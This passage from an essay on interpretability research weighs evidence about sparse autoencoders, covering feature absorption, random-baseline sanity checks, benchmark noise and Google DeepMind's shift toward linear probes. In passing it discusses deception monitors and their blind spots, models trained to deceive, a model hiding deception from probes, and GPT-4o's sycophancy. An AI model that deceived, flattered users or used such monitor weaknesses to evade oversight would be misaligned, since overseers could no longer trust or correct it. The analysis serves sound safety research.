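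Smith and colleagues also mentioned a flaw called feature absorption. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a latent in one of the Gemma Scope SAEs that seemed to respond to words starting with S. It responded to most of them but not to "short". A separate latent for the word "short" responded instead, and it contained a little of the "starts with S" pattern in addition to its own.

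Training for sparsity causes this, because it rewards the SAE for activating fewer latents. Ideally, the SAE would activate two latents on "short", one for the word and one for its first letter. It can activate just one by adding the first-letter information to the word's latent and leaving the first-letter latent off. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four artificial concepts. The SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but when one concept could occur only together with another, the latent for the more general concept stopped responding whenever the specific one was present.

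Absorption appeared in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the SAE's size or sparsity was not enough to remove it. A latent labelled "deception" could therefore miss a particular kind of deception that has its own latent. Matryoshka SAEs seem to reduce the problem, so it may be a flaw of current SAEs more than of the whole approach.

### Trained SAEs against random ones

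Nobody knows the true concepts in a language model, so in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (ICML 2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues first made artificial activations from 3,200 concepts they had chosen. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers that combined about 20 concepts. They gave four kinds of SAE the right number of latents and the right sparsity, which researchers have to guess for a real model.

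In the more realistic version, some concepts were far more common than others. All four kinds of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the concepts, almost all of which were common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every concept was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three recovered almost none, although they still explained about two-thirds of the variance.

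This was a hard problem, with 32 times as many concepts as numbers in each activation, and real models may be easier or harder. But the result shows that an SAE can reproduce activations fairly well without finding the concepts behind them. The bias toward common concepts is a problem for auditors, because the behavior they are looking for may be rare.

Korznikov and colleagues then used real models to compare ordinary SAEs with three kinds whose training was deliberately restricted. In a "frozen decoder" SAE, every latent's pattern is random and fixed, so training can change only when the latent is active. A "soft-frozen decoder" lets each pattern move a little from its random start. A "frozen encoder" SAE fixes a random encoder instead, so chance determines which inputs activate each latent most strongly. If the standard tests measured whether an SAE had learned real concepts, the ordinary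 SAE should have scored much higher than the other three.

| SAE on Gemma 2 2B | Variance explained | Detecting a concept with one latent | Changing one fact while leaving related facts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen SAE also scored 0.88 for how well its labels predicted when latents were active, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one.

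The paper's summary is a little generous in saying that the baselines "match" trained SAEs, because it takes the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline did well on all of them. Across several models and layers, trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They also did significantly better at detection in 21 of 30 and at changing facts in 20 of 30.

The soft-frozen SAE is also less random than it sounds. Its patterns must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. A pattern within that limit can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a real concept, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$, so it has plenty of room to learn. Tightening the limit to 0.95, which reduces that 0.6 to about 0.31, lowered the score for changing facts from 0.728 to 0.681. This room to learn can therefore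 explain at most part of the result, and the fully frozen decoder, which had none, still came close at detection.

The tests themselves are noisy. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran a standard set of SAE tests repeatedly on the same SAE. For detection with one latent, two single-run scores had to differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be meaningful. The gap between the trained SAE and the frozen decoder in the table is smaller, at 0.029. Two other tests in the set had a worse flaw than noise, since at some settings they gave an SAE lower scores the longer it trained. The most reliable test used the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues, and even it did not separate variants of the same design well.

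Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of how people evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm", which seems right. The findings mostly weaken the evidence for SAEs, since a high interpretability score no longer shows that an SAE has found the model's own concepts. They matter much less for a discovery that researchers have confirmed without the SAE. They apply to every team, because even a team that values discovery above all else needs to know that an SAE with mostly random parts can produce latents with sensible labels.

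### If most safety teams want the same thing

Most AI safety researchers want roughly what Google DeepMind's team wants, so perhaps its verdict holds for nearly all of them and the conditions on it hardly matter. The team thinks its pragmatic approach applies well beyond the big AI companies. It wrote that it had largely set aside its own advantages, such as access to frontier models, when giving its advice, and that simple methods need less computing power and so may suit outsiders even better.

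But this is a claim about how to choose research, and the verdict on SAEs is only one result of that approach. The team published its preferred research areas separately because it thought people could accept the approach and disagree about the areas. Gao and Christiano share the team's final goal but prefer ambitious work. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a reply to both the pragmatic and ambitious camps, argues that each is right about something important and misses something else. Anthropic's team has moved toward the pragmatic camp, yet it uses SAE latents to examine new models.

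The verdict is more relevant to teams that share the lab's goals. If a team, like the lab, wants to detect harms it can already name, has labelled examples, and would have to train its own SAEs, it has little reason to decide differently. If any of these conditions doesn't hold, the team has to redo part of the comparison.

### If the stated reasons are not the real ones

A company's researchers may have unpublished reasons for changing direction. In its December 2025 post, Google DeepMind's team asked whether it had done so because it needed to prove itself useful to Google. It said that it had a lot of autonomy to pursue long-term impact, and that its approach broadly matched what people outside such companies had argued for, including Buck Shlegeris, Stephen Casper and Jacob Steinhardt.

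The denial is weak evidence because the team would probably have written much the same thing if the suspicion were true. Support from outsiders is stronger evidence, but the post cites it for the general approach, not for the decision about SAEs. A suspicious reader could add that a company with a popular chatbot would want linear probes, which take little compute. Smith and colleagues expected the probes to have many practical uses in monitoring frontier models for unsafe behavior.

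On the other hand, the team had spent a year on SAEs and released a large collection of them, so it had some reason to report that they worked. It instead published results that made its earlier work look less valuable, so a self-serving explanation is less likely.

Hidden motives would also undermine some parts of the verdict much more than others. If the team secretly wanted to please Google, readers should distrust its account of which research matters most. But the probes' scores would be the same, and other groups can check them. Korznikov and colleagues, who declared no competing interests, have since used quite different experiments to document weaknesses in SAEs.

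### Whether task results favor shallow methods

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog essay from 2026, objects to judging interpretability by task results at all. It describes two ways to judge the research, by whether researchers learned something real about how a model works or by whether they improved a chosen number, such as how often a monitor catches deception. Pragmatic interpretability is supposed to use both, but the essay predicts that the second will crowd out the first, because studying a model's internals takes extra work and researchers who do it have to compete with methods that skip it. Over time, it argues, the methods that survive will be those that beat the baseline, whether or not they help anyone understand the model.

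The essay's main example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's activations into readable text. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to an explanation, and that the text could describe structure that isn't in the activation. The essay concludes that the method may fail by both standards, because it gives no traceable account of the model and could mislead people who rely on it for safety.

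Google DeepMind's team had partly anticipated this and suggested tasks that test understanding directly, such as finding the smallest change to a prompt that stops a model from acting deceptively. A commenter under the March 2025 post proposed a similar test for SAEs. Researchers could check whether a probe predicts what the model will do next, such as refuse, rather than whether it agrees with people's labels for harmful requests. An SAE that had found the model's own representation of harm might do better on that test than on the one the team ran.

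The essay is a good argument against badly chosen tasks but a weaker one against tasks in general. Still, it limits what other teams can conclude from the harmful-intent result. A team that wants to know how a model represents harm can't use the winning linear probe as a substitute for that understanding.

*No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* argues that tools like probes let people postpone the work of understanding a model until they have to validate the tool. This is fine for jailbreaks, because a person can read the text and decide whether the probe was right. But the text may not show whether a model is hiding deception, so nobody can be sure what a high score on a deception probe means. By this argument, the linear probe's success should carry over to other harms that people can recognize by reading, but not to a model's secret intentions.

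### Restating a verdict

Anyone who wants to use another team's verdict can begin by looking in the original announcement for answers to seven questions. If an answer isn't in the announcement, it is better to write "not stated" than to guess.

| Question | Google DeepMind's March 2025 announcement |
|---|---|
| Who decided? | The mechanistic interpretability team |
| For which goal? | Understanding that is imperfect but good enough to be useful, for example to tell whether a model is only pretending to be aligned |
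| On which task? | Detecting harmful requests in unfamiliar kinds of prompt, along with other groups' results on probing, steering and forgetting |
| Against what? | In the test, linear probes; in the choice of research, comparing models, models trained to deceive, and reasoning models |
| At what cost? | A major up-front cost to train SAEs, plus the cost of research; no figures stated |
| Until when? | "For the moment", with a return possible if SAEs' core problems ease or a promising direction appears |
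| Which parts are about SAEs themselves? | They lose information, weakly active latents are hard to interpret, absorption distorts latents, and SAEs are unlikely to transform interpretability soon |

The question of what SAEs were compared against has two answers because the team made two comparisons. SAEs performed worse than linear probes in the experiment, but the team didn't leave SAE research to work on linear probes.

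The answers in the last row hold for anyone who uses similar SAEs. For the other rows, readers should check whether the conclusion still holds given their own goal, task, alternatives and budget. Different readers will need different things from the announcement, and a faithful summary of it will differ for each of them too.

**An engineer building a monitor for known harms** has nearly the same task as the one in the test, so the experiment matters much more than the decision. A fair summary would be:

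Google DeepMind researchers found that a linear probe on one Gemma model detected unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests almost perfectly on a carefully cleaned dataset. The probe takes little compute, and it did better than probes that used sparse autoencoders.

The engineer should try a linear probe first, then test it on real traffic and set the alarm threshold there. Smith and colleagues got about the same performance whether they took the highest score anywhere in the prompt or read the activations only at the marker that ends the user's turn, so reading only at the marker may be enough. SAEs could still help clean the training data, and they don't have to come from the monitored model, because the aim is to find flaws in the data. If the messages differ greatly from any available training data, as they did for Rakuten, SAE probes are also worth trying.

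**A researcher auditing models for unknown problems** has a task that the main experiment didn't cover:

Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its research on improving sparse autoencoders after the autoencoders did poorly at detecting a known kind of harm. The team still expected them to help investigate mysterious behavior in models.

This researcher can keep using SAEs but should worry about their flaws. If no latent for deception is active, the SAE may lack one, or a more specific latent may have activated in its place. If one is active, its label may be wrong. One commenter under the post wasn't sure that SAEs produce better ideas than questioning the model, which takes much less work to set up. An auditor could compare the two on a model with a known hidden problem.

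**A funder choosing between fields** learns the least, because the team compared SAEs with other interpretability research and never compared interpretability with anything else:

One leading team moved effort from sparse autoencoders to other interpretability research. The team speculated that its field had somewhat over-invested in sparse autoencoders, but didn't say whether interpretability as a whole deserves more or less money.

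The funder might reasonably scrutinize a proposal for another SAE design more closely and ask whether the design beats the random baselines of Korznikov and colleagues. But cutting an interpretability budget because of this announcement would be a mistake. The team's best alternative was to study reasoning models with a big company's resources, and the funder's grantees may not have that option.

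For the larger choice, the funder needs evidence from outside the announcement. Potts (2025), *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, is useful here because Potts co-wrote AxBench, one of the studies in which SAEs did badly, but is still enthusiastic about interpretability. He had no example of interpretability clearly making AI safer. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, for example, people noticed from its behavior and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would spend heavily on adversarial testing of its behavior now, and also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, for when those tests begin to fail.

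*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* also recommends keeping interpretability as one part of a portfolio and being realistic about what it can deliver. Neither source specifies how large that part should be. To set the size, a funder would have to estimate what the next grant could achieve in each field. Google DeepMind's team had no reason to make that estimate when it decided what to do next.
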